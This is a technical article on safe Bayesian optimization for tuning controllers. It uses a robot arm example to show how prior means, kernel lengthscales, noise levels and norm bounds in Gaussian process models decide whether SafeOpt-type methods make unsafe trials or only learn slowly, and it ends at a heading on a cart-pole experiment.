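# Prior information in safe Bayesian optimization: simulators, related tasks and learned priors

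## Safe Bayesian optimization and what the prior does in it

Bayesian optimization is a method for tuning a process when every trial is expensive. It fits a probabilistic model to the results so far, predicts how untested settings would perform, and uses those predictions to choose the next trial. Engineers have applied it to robots, machine tools and machine-learning software. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's tuning service Vizier, which relies on the method, has optimized parameters for more than 70 million problems.

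Safe Bayesian optimization requires every trial made during tuning to respect a safety limit, whereas ordinary constrained Bayesian optimization requires only the final setting to do so. The strict version suits problems where a single bad trial can damage equipment or hurt a patient. Its best-known algorithm is SafeOpt. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Sui, Gotovos and colleagues tested it on data from rats with spinal cord injuries. The task was to find electrical stimulation patterns that activate the leg muscles strongly without ever trying a pattern that falls below a threshold. Later users have mostly been control engineers. For example, *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) uses SafeOpt to tune the controller of an industrial motion stage that has to be accurate to less than a micrometre.

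The running example is a robot arm whose controller has a gain, a number that sets how hard the motor reacts to an error in position. At a low gain the arm lags behind its target. Raising the gain makes it faster and more accurate, up to a point where the arm starts to vibrate hard enough to wear out its bearings. Nobody knows in advance where that point lies, and the only way to learn how much the arm vibrates at a given gain is to run it there. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) deals with the same problem on a grinding machine, whose gains must keep vibration and overshoot low. In the robot arm example, x is the gain, and the safety function h(x) is the vibration limit minus the vibration at gain x. A gain is safe when h(x) is at least 0. The objective f(x) measures how accurately the arm follows its target.

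Trials alone cannot show that an untested gain is safe. A test at gain 2 gives no information about gain 2.1 without a prior, here the assumption that nearby gains behave alike. This assumption must be made before the first trial.

### The Gaussian process model

SafeOpt and nearly all its relatives express the prior as a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions that gives a mean and a standard deviation at every input. Two ingredients define it. The prior mean m(x) is the value one expects at x before any trial. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the function's values at two inputs, and it settles how much a trial at one gain reveals about another. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

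$$k(x,x') = \kappa^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The kernel variance κ² sets the overall size of the variation. Before any trial, the function's value at any given gain lies within κ of the prior mean with probability 0.68. The lengthscale ℓ sets the distance over which values stay correlated. Two gains much closer together than ℓ should give nearly the same vibration, while the vibrations at gains several lengthscales apart are almost uncorrelated. A short lengthscale therefore allows the function to change quickly.

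Suppose the robot has run at n gains and returned noisy measurements **y** of h. Conditioning the GP on these data yields another GP, the posterior, with mean and variance

$$\mu(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K + s^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m})$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K + s^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the tested gains, **k**(x) lists the kernel values between x and each tested gain, **m** holds the prior means at the tested gains, s² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The posterior mean is the prior mean shifted towards the data, with a larger shift where x is close to a tested gain. The posterior variance is the kernel variance, reduced near the data.

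The variance formula does not include the measurements **y**. With a fixed kernel, the model's uncertainty depends only on the kernel and where the trials took place, so an unexpected measurement shifts the mean but does not widen the error bars. Ordinary Bayesian optimization reduces this problem by refitting the lengthscale and kernel variance as data come in, whereas safe Bayesian optimization usually keeps the user's initial values for the whole run. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, kept both parameters fixed throughout their experiments because refitting on data that the algorithm itself has chosen can produce confidence intervals that miss the true function.

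### The safe set

The posterior gives an interval for h at every gain, μ(x) ± βσ(x), where the confidence multiplier β is the number of standard deviations on each side. The safe set contains the gains whose lower confidence bound μ(x) − βσ(x) is at least 0, and the algorithm may try only those gains.

For example, let the prior mean be 0, κ = 1, the noise standard deviation s = 0.1 and β = 2. Before any trial the lower bound is −2 at every gain, so no gain can be certified as safe. The user must therefore supply a safe seed, at least one setting known to be safe at the start, such as the cautious gain that the manufacturer shipped. If a trial of the robot there measures h = 1, well inside the limit, the lower bound rises above 0 for all gains within 0.46 lengthscales of the seed, and those gains can then be tried. With β = 3 the distance falls to 0.31 lengthscales.

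In the original SafeOpt, a single function served as both objective and safety measure, so a setting was safe if its performance stayed above a threshold. This works badly for robots because a high gain can track the target well on average and still cause overshoot or shaking. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore gave the objective and each safety limit its own model and kernel, and updated all the models from each trial. In the robot example, one GP models accuracy and another models the vibration margin, and only the second determines which gains are allowed.

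Sui and colleagues also assumed a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply the function can change, and used it to certify that settings near safe ones are also safe. They noted that one can rely on the confidence bounds alone in practice. Berkenkamp and colleagues did so, arguing that the kernel already contains a smoothness assumption and is easier to specify. They proved that the trials remain safe under this rule, but could no longer prove that the search eventually explores everything it could safely reach.

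### One round of SafeOpt

Each round begins with the posterior for f and h and the safe set derived from it. The algorithm then marks two kinds of gain in the safe set. A *maximizer* is a safe gain that might still be the best one, because its upper confidence bound on f is at least as high as the highest lower confidence bound on f in the safe set. An *expander* is a safe gain where a favourable measurement, equal to the upper confidence bound on h, would add at least one new gain to the safe set. Expanders are usually near the edge of the safe set.

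The algorithm picks the gain with the widest confidence interval among the maximizers and expanders, using the wider of each gain's intervals for f and h. The robot runs at that gain, the sensors measure accuracy and vibration, and the algorithm updates both models before the next round. The search can stop once no candidate's interval is wider than a tolerance ε, and the algorithm then returns the safe gain with the highest lower bound on f.

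Picking the most uncertain candidate balances the two aims without any weighting. Early on, the widest intervals lie at the border of the safe set, so the algorithm mostly expands the set. When measurements there come close to the limit, trials shift towards gains that could be optimal. Berkenkamp and colleagues saw this pattern when they tuned two gains of a small quadrotor, starting from gains with which it flew badly but stably. The first three trials clustered around the starting point to establish a safe region, the next ones spread out more coarsely, and the last ones refined the best area. After 30 trials the quadrotor responded quickly and smoothly, and no trial had been unsafe.

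Exploring the whole border of the safe set can waste trials when the best gain lies well inside it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE, a goal-directed variant in which an ordinary optimizer proposes a setting and the algorithm gathers only the safety data it needs to decide whether that setting is allowed. In *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021), GoOSE tuned three controller gains from one safe starting point without violating any constraint, whereas constrained Bayesian optimization also found the optimum but violated constraints on the way. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that chooses the safe trial most informative about the safety of other settings, using only the GP posterior. These methods choose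 their next trial differently, but they use the same kind of model to determine which settings are safe.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability chosen by the user, every trial in the run is safe and the algorithm finds, after a finite number of trials, a setting within ε of the best one it could reach. The guarantee does not extend to a better safe region separated from the seed by a band of damaging gains, because no safe method that learns step by step from the seed will cross that band.

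The theorem assumes a safe seed and bounded noise. Its assumptions about the prior are that the kernel is correct and that the user knows a valid bound on the norm of h in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS).

The RKHS is the family of functions that one can build from the kernel, by adding up copies of it centred at different inputs, each with its own weight, and taking limits of such sums. A correct kernel is one whose family contains the true h. Choosing the right type of kernel is not always enough for this, because the lengthscale also affects which functions belong to the family; a wrong lengthscale can thus void the guarantee. The RKHS norm measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. For a sum with weights α₁, α₂, … at points x₁, x₂, … it is

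$$\|h\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j)}$$

Functions that vary gently at the scale of ℓ have a small norm, and functions with sharp swings over short distances have a large one. The norm also limits how far h can fall between two gains. If it is at most B, then

$$|h(x) - h(x')| \le B\sqrt{k(x,x) - 2k(x,x') + k(x',x')}$$

With κ = 1 and B = 2, h can drop by no more than 0.9 over a distance of 0.46 lengthscales. When the prior mean is not 0, the condition applies to the difference between the true function and the prior mean. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same condition to a model of a robot's dynamics and therefore treats B as a limit on the prior model's error. The prior model can come from any source, as long as the user can bound its error.

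The norm bound enters the algorithm through β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a form that a computer can evaluate after each trial. For a noise variance s² below 1 it amounts to

$$\beta = B + \frac{R}{s}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + \frac{K}{s^2}\right) + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

where R bounds the size of the noise in a statistical sense. In the robot example, with B = 2, R = s = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, one trial gives β ≈ 5.7. The newly certified region around the seed then reaches 0.14 lengthscales, less than a third of what β = 2 allowed. With B = 10 the lower bound is negative even at the gain just tested, so the first trial adds nothing to the safe set. A second trial at the same gain, if h comes out at 1 again, extends the set by less than 0.02 lengthscales.

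This requirement is hard to meet because nobody has a reliable way to work out B for a real machine. Fiedler and colleagues went through the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm and found none that turns an engineer's knowledge into a number. Guessing high can leave the search stuck if the bound is far too large. Most practitioners skip the calculation and fix β at 2 or 3. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) still requires the user to provide a norm bound, along with safe starting parameters and a kernel, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes that the norm itself is known.

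Fiedler and colleagues tested how often a fixed β leads to unsafe trials. They generated a test function whose norm they knew and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times from random safe starting points. With β fixed at 2, an unsafe trial occurred in 2,862 runs. With β computed from the true norm and δ = 0.01, none occurred. When they used a norm that was too low, 2.5, in the formula, the count rose to 1,338, although the formula itself was sound. These results are for one synthetic function, and the quadrotor flew safely with β = 2, so a fixed multiplier is not reckless in every application. Stenger and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "cautious", which seems fair, but it has no safety guarantee and how well it works depends on how well the kernel fits.

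### Why a vague prior is slow

A user who knows little about the robot will choose a vague prior, with a mean of 0, a short lengthscale and a large kernel variance. Each of these choices increases the number of trials needed. The mean of 0 is at the safety limit, so the lower bound falls back to −βκ away from the data, and a new gain can be certified as safe only after a trial nearby. The shorter the lengthscale, the closer that trial must be. In the example above, covering a range of gains ten lengthscales wide takes a dozen or more successive steps outward, and halving the lengthscale roughly doubles that number. Raising κ from 1 to 2 cuts the reach of the first trial from 0.46 to 0.24 lengthscales. When several gains are tuned at once, the region to be certified grows much faster still.

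Sui and colleagues' bound on the number of trials grows with β² and with the information gain, which measures how much there is to learn about a function under the given kernel. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the less knowledge the prior contains, the more evaluations on the real system the search requires.

Suppose the robot has a more informative prior, because earlier experience suggests that h is about 1 over the whole range of gains, give or take 0.3. Then m(x) = 1 and κ = 0.3. With β = 2, the lower bound is 0.4 everywhere before the robot has moved, so it can skip the dozen steps outward. This saves many trials if the experience is sound. But if the arm in fact shakes itself apart at high gains, the prior allows the trial that destroys it. The GP formulas give the same lower bound in both cases, so they can't distinguish them.

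Control engineers have made little use of this opportunity. Of the 110 hardware studies of Bayesian optimization that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, only three report a prior mean other than zero or a constant. Yet the information often exists, and it has three main sources. Simulator runs can be used to build the prior mean. Data from a related task, such as last year's model of the same arm, can improve predictions for the new one through a GP that models both together, as in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024). Data from many earlier tasks can be used to fit the prior itself, which *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2023) proposes as a replacement for designing it by hand.

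## Which errors in a prior cause violations and which only slow learning

The effect of an error in the prior depends on its direction and on whether it is in the model of the safety function h or the objective f. In the model of h, an error that raises the lower confidence bound adds settings that do not belong in the safe set, and the algorithm may then run one of them on the real system. An error that lowers the bound removes settings that do belong, so the search needs more trials or stops. An error in the model of f only changes where the algorithm looks within the safe set, so the search takes extra trials or ends with a mediocre setting.

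The table shows which direction of error in each assumption causes violations and which only slows learning, for the usual case of a prior mean at or near the safety limit. The noise level and the norm bound B are not strictly part of the prior, but the user sets them at the same time and they enter the same confidence bound.

| Assumption | Set too high or too long | Set too low or too short |
|---|---|---|
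| Safety model: lengthscale | Safe set too large, unsafe trials | Safe set too small, many short steps |
| Safety model: kernel variance | Safe set too small, slow search | Safe set too large, unsafe trials |
| Safety model: noise level | Safe set too small, repeated measurements | Safe set too large, unsafe trials |
| Safety model: prior mean | Safe set too large, possibly before any trial | Safe set too small, slow search |
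| Safety model: norm bound B or multiplier β | Safe set too small, search may never leave the seed | Safe set too large, unsafe trials |
| Objective model: lengthscale | Search may settle on a mediocre setting | Extra trials |
| Objective model: kernel variance or multiplier | Extra trials | Search may settle too early |

The errors in the safety rows all affect safety through the lower bound μ(x) − βσ(x). A longer lengthscale raises the assumed correlation between tested and untested gains, which reduces σ at the untested ones. A smaller kernel variance reduces σ everywhere. A smaller noise level gives each reading more weight, which reduces σ near the data. A higher prior mean raises μ where data are sparse, and a smaller norm bound lowers β. Setting the task correlation too high in a multi-task GP has a similar effect, because source data then narrow the target's interval more than they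 should.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires a prior broad enough to contain the robot's true dynamics and informative enough to certify at least one safe policy. A prior that is as cautious as possible in every row of the table will fail the second requirement.

### One reading and three lengthscales

Take a kernel variance of 1, a prior mean of 0 and β = 2, and suppose the robot arm has run once, at its factory gain, with a noise-free reading of h = 1. The algorithm is considering a gain 0.5 higher. Write ρ for the kernel value between the two gains, which is their correlation because the variance is 1. The posterior mean at the candidate is then ρ, the standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²), and the lower bound is

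$$\rho - 2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \rho = \exp\left(-\frac{0.5^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Let the true lengthscale be 0.5, and compare it with assumed values four times too long and four times too short.

| | ℓ = 0.5 (true) | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Lower bound | −0.98 | 0.48 | −2.00 |
| Chance of a violation under the model | 22% | 0.004% | 50% |
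| Decision | Excluded | Admitted | Excluded |

With the true lengthscale, the algorithm correctly rejects the candidate, which has about a 22% chance of being unsafe. With the long lengthscale, it admits the candidate because the chance under that model is about 5,000 times smaller. With the short lengthscale, it correctly rejects the candidate but also rejects gains that it should allow. It certifies gains only up to 0.06 away from the factory setting, compared with 0.24 under the true model.

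With ℓ = 2 the safe set extends past the candidate at 0.5 to a distance of 0.94, where the real chance of a violation rises to 43%. SafeOpt's early trials go mostly to the edge of the safe set, where the error does the most harm. The error can't be detected from the single reading of 1, because that value is equally probable under all three lengthscales.

The same calculation works for errors in the other assumptions. If the lengthscale is right but the user sets the kernel's standard deviation κ to 0.25 instead of 1, the lower bound at the candidate is 0.21 and the algorithm admits the candidate. The reading of 1 is then four standard deviations from the prior mean, which an attentive user would notice, but the posterior variance does not depend on the reading's value.

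Suppose the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 but the user enters 0.1. After a reading of 1, the lower bound at the tested gain is 0.79. With the correct noise level it would be −0.09, too low to certify even the gain that has just run. A single noise level may also not fit the whole range, since a vibration sensor could well be noisier at high gains than at the factory setting. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* criticises most safe algorithms for assuming noise of the same size everywhere and without heavy tails, because the noise in many applications meets neither condition. It bounds the noise with high probability for each noise model and builds that bound into the confidence intervals.

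An optimistic prior mean is the only one of these errors that can certify a setting before any trial. The lower bound is then m(x) − βκ, so the safe set includes every setting whose prior mean exceeds β standard deviations. With κ = 1 and β = 2, the mean must be above 2. With κ = 0.3, as in the informed prior for the robot arm, it need only be above 0.6, and that prior had a mean of 1 at every gain. Later readings correct the error only nearby. If the arm returns h = 0.4 at the factory gain, two standard deviations below the prior mean, the lower bound two lengthscales away is still 0.32, so the gain there remains in the safe set.

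An optimistic prior mean also reverses the lengthscale row of the table. In an example with m = 1 and κ = 0.3 as before, a noise-free reading gives h = 0.1, which is barely safe. With the true lengthscale of 0.5, the lower bound at a gain 0.5 away is −0.02, so the algorithm rejects that gain. With a lengthscale of 0.125, the low reading has almost no influence at that distance, so the bound returns to its prior value of 0.4 and the algorithm admits the gain. The common advice to choose a short lengthscale when in doubt is therefore sound only if the prior mean cannot certify a gain as safe by itself. This condition matters for every method that builds a prior mean from a simulator or from earlier tasks.

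### Heuristic multipliers and Real-β-SafeOpt

As Fiedler and colleagues stress, fixing β at a constant such as 2 or 3 voids SafeOpt's guarantee. The theorem requires a β larger than B, the bound on the function's norm, so for a function with norm 10, a β of 2 is less than a fifth of the required value. The user cannot safely tune β on the machine either, because only an unsafe trial would reveal that β is too small.

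One experiment tested how often a confidence band with β = 2 contains the whole function, using 100 random functions of norm 10 and 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings from each. The lengthscale, noise level and kernel were all correct. On average, the band missed the function somewhere in 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, close to the largest possible with that average, which suggests that the band almost always held for some functions and almost always failed for others. A user cannot tell in advance which kind they are optimizing.

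A miss causes an unsafe trial only if it occurs on the lower side, near the limit, at a setting the algorithm goes on to try, so unsafe runs are rarer than misses. With β = 2, 2,862 of 10,000 runs were unsafe on a function that the researchers selected because it produced many violations. That choice is legitimate for testing a guarantee, which has to hold for every function in the family. The average over all 100 functions, 3.95%, is a better estimate of what a typical user would encounter.

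Their fix, Real-β-SafeOpt, recomputes SafeOpt's β after every trial with the formula they recommend. The extra computation is negligible for a few dozen trials. The next table compares it with the constant multiplier on the 100 functions, with 10,000 runs for each. Final performance is the share of the distance from the safety limit to the function's maximum that the search covered.

| Multiplier | Runs that did not start | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
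|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Computed, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Computed, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Computed, B = 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

Setting the bound B four times too small caused violations, while setting it twice too large caused none but left two thirds of the runs stuck at the start. Even the correct bound blocked 30% of the runs, so the guarantee can prevent learning when all its inputs are right. The two unsafe variants scored better on final performance, so an engineer who compared methods only by the controller they delivered would pick one that sometimes violates the safety constraints.

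Real-β-SafeOpt removes the heuristic but requires the user to supply B. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms as long as they depend on this number. That conclusion is hard to dispute where a single failure is unacceptable. Where occasional violations are tolerable, the 3.95% average violation rate may be acceptable in exchange for a search that nearly always gets started.

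### Wrong kernels

The norm bound B is specific to a kernel. If the kernel is wrong, B has to bound the norm of h in the wrong kernel's family, and a lengthscale that is too short has a very different effect from one that is too long. If it is too short, the family still contains h. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) uses a lemma from earlier work by Bull, which shows that, for one tuned parameter, shortening the lengthscale from ℓ to ℓ′ multiplies the norm by at most √(ℓ/ℓ′). A lengthscale at a fifth of the true value therefore raises the norm by a factor of at most about 2.2, which a user can cover with a larger B.

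A lengthscale that is too long can put h outside the family altogether. Take a function made of a single bump with the shape of a squared exponential of width a. Its squared norm under a squared exponential kernel with lengthscale ℓ is proportional to

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\left(\left(\tfrac{\ell^2}{2} - a^2\right)\omega^2\right) d\omega$$

where ω is frequency. The integral is finite only if ℓ is less than √2 times a. Once the assumed lengthscale is more than about 41% too long, the norm is infinite and no choice of B makes the confidence band valid. Rougher kernels are more forgiving. With the Matérn-3/2 kernel, a common choice for functions less smooth than the squared exponential allows, a lengthscale four times too long keeps h in the family but can multiply its norm by up to eight.

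Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, tested SafeOpt with a lengthscale of 2.7, three times the true value of 0.9. The safety function was a sum of ten squared exponential bumps, and its norm was 1.69. In runs of 50 noise-free trials, the cumulative share of unsafe trials stayed above 30% for much of the run, including at trial 25, when SafeOpt had reached 94.5% of the best possible objective value. The share fell later, presumably because the unsafe readings shrank the safe set. With the correct kernel, there were no violations when the norm bound was at or above the true norm, but they reappeared when the bound was too small.

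The researchers also gave SafeOpt a norm bound ten times the true norm, together with the long lengthscale and noisy measurements. SafeOpt kept violations within the required rate only when the noise was large. The tenfold margin did not help because the function's norm is infinite under the assumed kernel, as the integral shows. Large noise helped because it widens the confidence intervals, which made the search more cautious for a reason unrelated to the wrong lengthscale.

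Fiedler and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with Real-β-SafeOpt and a method of their own whose safety check uses only bounds on the function's slope and on the noise. They again used 100 random functions of norm 10 and 10,000 runs per function. Each run had 20 trials and started from one safe setting near the function's peak. They set the safety limit a little below the function's average value, which made a substantial part of the range unsafe. The functions came from a Matérn kernel, and Real-β-SafeOpt received the true norm under that kernel.

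When the model's lengthscale was four times the true one, violations occurred in 12.57% of all runs. The paper does not say which algorithm this figure is for, but it must be Real-β-SafeOpt, because the slope-based method is safe by construction with any kernel when its slope and noise limits are correct, as they were in these experiments. Fiedler and colleagues also report violations in 943 of the 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. This is lower than the average over all functions, so the two figures cannot both describe the same set of runs. A misplaced decimal point in either would explain the discrepancy. Until the violations are recounted, the experiment is good evidence that too long a lengthscale can cause violations even when β is computed correctly, but poor evidence of how often this happens.

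The version of SafeOpt in this experiment also uses a known limit on the function's slope to extend its safe set, and that limit was valid. An overconfident lower bound could therefore cause violations only by overstating h at settings already in the safe set. The popular variant without a slope limit adds new settings directly from the GP's lower bound, as in the worked example, so the same error would probably affect it more.

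With a lengthscale 0.2 times the true value, both algorithms found worse settings than with the long lengthscale, which is the stalling that the table predicts. Fiedler and colleagues report no violation figure for this case. Strictly, the guarantee did not apply here either, because the norm under the shorter lengthscale may exceed the value of 10 that they entered. In practice, the wider intervals from the short lengthscale probably compensated for a norm bound that was too low.

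They also tried the wrong kernel family, fitting a squared exponential GP to functions from a Matérn-3/2 kernel with the same lengthscale. Search performance was essentially the same as with the correct family, and they suspect that the right lengthscale matters more than the right family. That seems a fair reading of the performance results. The experiment provides little evidence about safety, because they report no violation count for it and functions as rough as Matérn-3/2 ones generally lie outside the squared exponential family.

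### Errors in the objective model

When f and h have separate models, as in Berkenkamp and colleagues' quadrotor experiments, the model of f does not affect the safe set. Zhang and colleagues fixed the objective's multiplier at 3 throughout because the safety guarantee does not depend on it.

An error in the objective's lengthscale can still hurt performance. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) give the example of an objective that is almost a straight line except for one bump, which contains the maximum. If the lengthscale is too long, the confidence band misses the bump and the search keeps sampling a lower peak elsewhere, which can leave the robot with a mediocre gain permanently. If the lengthscale is too short, the search examines regions that a better model would have ruled out, which only delays finding a good gain.

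The separation between errors that cause violations and errors that only slow learning is weaker in two situations. First, the original SafeOpt and Fiedler and colleagues' experiments use a single function as both objective and safety constraint, so any error in the model is a safety error. Second, if the safety model is already wrong, the objective model affects how much harm follows. An objective model that wrongly predicts excellent accuracy at high gains will send the robot towards the high-gain end of the safe set, where the wrongly certified gains are likely to be.

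### Refitting the kernel during the run

Ordinary Bayesian optimization refits the kernel as data arrive, but in a safe search this may not correct a rough prior early enough. Refitting usually means choosing the lengthscale and kernel variance that make the observed readings most probable. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, point out that with few readings this criterion often distinguishes poorly between short and long lengthscales, because both explain the data. The fitted lengthscale may then be too long. Combined with a low kernel variance, it gives error bounds that grow too slowly away from the data.

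The robot arm shows how easily this happens. A manufacturer's cautious gain is probably on a plateau where vibration hardly changes. Suppose two trials 0.2 apart return h = 1 and h = 0.9, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a kernel variance of 1. These readings are about twice as probable under a lengthscale of 2 as under the true value of 0.5. A refit that compared the two lengthscales would give 2, and the search would then repeat the mistake in the worked example, this time because of its own data.

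More data of the same kind do not help. Berkenkamp and colleagues trace the problem to the model. Functions drawn from a GP with a standard kernel vary at about the same rate everywhere, so a few readings from one region appear to determine the lengthscale for the whole range. But the safety theorem covers functions that can be flat in one place and steep in another. In their example, most of the posterior probability fell on lengthscales well above the true one, although the prior favoured short ones. Averaging over many plausible lengthscales did not bring the true function back inside the confidence band.

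A safe search collects data only from the safe set, which makes an overlong lengthscale harder to correct. A robot arm may run smoothly over a wide range of gains and then hit a resonance. Every reading before the resonance supports a long lengthscale, and the reading that would correct it lies in the region the algorithm is supposed to avoid, so the correction may arrive only through a violation. It can come in time if h begins to fall well before it reaches 0 and the steps are short compared with the width of the slope, because the refit then includes safe readings from the decline. The safe readings cannot establish whether a machine behaves this way, so that has to be known beforehand.

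Berkenkamp and colleagues' remedy for ordinary optimization is to steadily shorten the lengthscale and raise the norm bound during the run, regardless of the data. Eventually the function family becomes large enough to contain the true function, after which the confidence band is valid and the search converges. Until then, the band may be wrong. In an ordinary search this leads to some poor trials, but in a safe search it could break the arm, so the method restores convergence but not safety.

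Capone and colleagues address safety directly. They start from a probability distribution over lengthscales, update it with the readings, and take an interval that contains the true value with high probability. The error bound then uses the standard deviation for the shortest lengthscale in the interval, with the multiplier

$$\gamma\left(\beta_{\max} + \frac{2\lVert \mathbf{y}\rVert}{s}\right)$$

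where β_max is the largest multiplier needed for any lengthscale in the interval, ‖**y**‖ is the length of the vector of readings and s is the noise standard deviation. For one tuned parameter, γ is the square root of the ratio between the longest and shortest lengthscales. Their experiments found this bound significantly better than an ordinary GP and than one that averages over lengthscales.

Taken literally, the formula is very cautious. A single reading of 1 with s = 0.1 makes the second term 20, and the lower bound is then negative even at the gain just tested. Capone and colleagues allow a smaller term if the posterior means under different lengthscales are close. The user must also choose the starting distribution over lengthscales before the first trial. If that distribution gives almost no weight to short lengthscales, the interval can miss the true lengthscale.

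The norm bound B can also be re-estimated, as *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) does in every round. The method generates many random functions from the kernel's family that agree with the readings up to noise, computes their norms, and takes one of the largest as B. These functions differ widely when there are few readings, but they approach the true function as readings accumulate, and the estimate tightens. The researchers tested the method on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum, and report better performance and safety than SafeOpt with a guessed norm.

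The proof assumes that the true function's norm and the norms of the random functions are drawn from the same distribution. A vibration curve with one sharp resonance outside the explored range could easily be an exception, and no safe measurement would reveal it. The kernel also stays fixed, so any error in the assumed lengthscale carries over to the norm estimate.

When the prior mean alone cannot certify any point as safe, these results favour refitting mainly in the direction that shrinks the safe set. Adopting a shorter lengthscale, a larger variance or more noise does this, and at worst slows the search. Adopting a longer lengthscale, a smaller variance or less noise enlarges the safe set on the evidence of safe readings only, so an engineer should accept such a change only with a reason to believe that the untested gains behave like the tested ones.

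## Using a simulator as a cheap second source of information

A safe search can only run the robot arm at gains it has certified as safe, so its measurements provide little information about gains where the arm might shake. A simulator can run at any gain, because a simulated crash wastes only computing time. Engineers often already have one from designing the machine. But a simulator is imperfect, so the GP has to account for the difference between simulated and real results.

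*Virtual vs. Real* (Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) models data from the simulator and the machine with a single GP. The method chooses the next setting and whether to try it in simulation or on the machine. It minimises an objective, such as the error in following a target, and has no safety constraint. But the same model can describe the safety function h, and a safe version needs only a few changes.

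### One GP for two sources

The model splits the cost J on the real system into the simulated cost and an error:

$$J(x) = J_{\text{sim}}(x) + J_{\text{err}}(x)$$

Each part has its own GP, with its own prior mean and kernel. A label δ records where a result comes from, with δ = 1 for a real trial and δ = 0 for a simulation. The covariance between two results is then

$$k\big((x,\delta),(x',\delta')\big) = k_{\text{sim}}(x,x') + \delta\,\delta'\,k_{\text{err}}(x,x')$$

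The product δδ′ equals 1 only when both results come from the real system, so two real trials share both the simulated part and the error part, while a real trial and a simulation share only the simulated part.

Suppose k_sim has a variance of 0.9 and k_err a variance of 0.1, so that the real value has a prior variance of 1. A noise-free simulation at some gain reduces the variance there to 0.1. It also shifts the predicted real value by the difference between the simulated result and its prior mean. A real trial at the same gain removes the remaining uncertainty, and the difference between the two results gives the simulator's error there. The model then uses k_err to predict the error at nearby gains.

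A common extension, which Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2000, multiplies the simulated part by a factor ρ that the algorithm estimates from data. If ρ is 0.8, changing a setting changes the real system's output by four fifths of what the simulator predicts, apart from the error term.

A simpler approach is to fit a curve to the simulated results and use it as the prior mean. The GP then treats the curve as exact, even at settings that were not simulated. *Comparison of Multi-Fidelity Modelling Methods for Bayesian Optimization* (Tönnis, Kaven and Cramer, 2025) tested both approaches on four synthetic functions, with 100 runs each. On three functions, the model with the factor ρ needed on average 5.8, 10.1 and 8.6 fewer steps than an ordinary GP, and on the fourth it needed about the same number. On one function, a polynomial prior mean reached the optimum in only 68 of 100 runs, while the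 ordinary GP always succeeded. In the failed runs, the polynomial was probably misleading from the start. It was nearly a straight line, the fitted lengthscale became long and the predicted variance small, and the search kept sampling the edge of the range. These failures only wasted trials, but the same errors in a safety model could have led to unsafe trials.

### Information per unit of effort

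Marco and colleagues choose the next run with entropy search, an algorithm that picks trials for what they reveal about the location of the optimum. It uses the GP to calculate, for every setting, the probability that this setting has the lowest cost on the real system. The entropy of this distribution is high when many settings could be the best and close to 0 when one of them almost certainly is. For each possible run, the algorithm calculates the expected reduction in entropy, ΔH, and divides it by the effort t of the run:

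$$\max_{x,\; i \in \{\text{sim},\,\text{real}\}} \; \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta H_i(x)]}{t_i}$$

The effort can be the time a run takes. Without dividing by effort, the algorithm would always choose the real system, because a simulation provides information about only one part of the cost. If a simulation takes 1 second and a real trial takes 30, the algorithm simulates as long as the best simulation provides more than a thirtieth of the information of the best real trial. Each simulation leaves less uncertainty for later ones to remove, so eventually a real trial provides more information per second. The algorithm can return to the simulator afterwards. Setting the simulator's effort too high leads to more real trials than necessary, but the search still finds the optimum.

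### The cart-pole experiment

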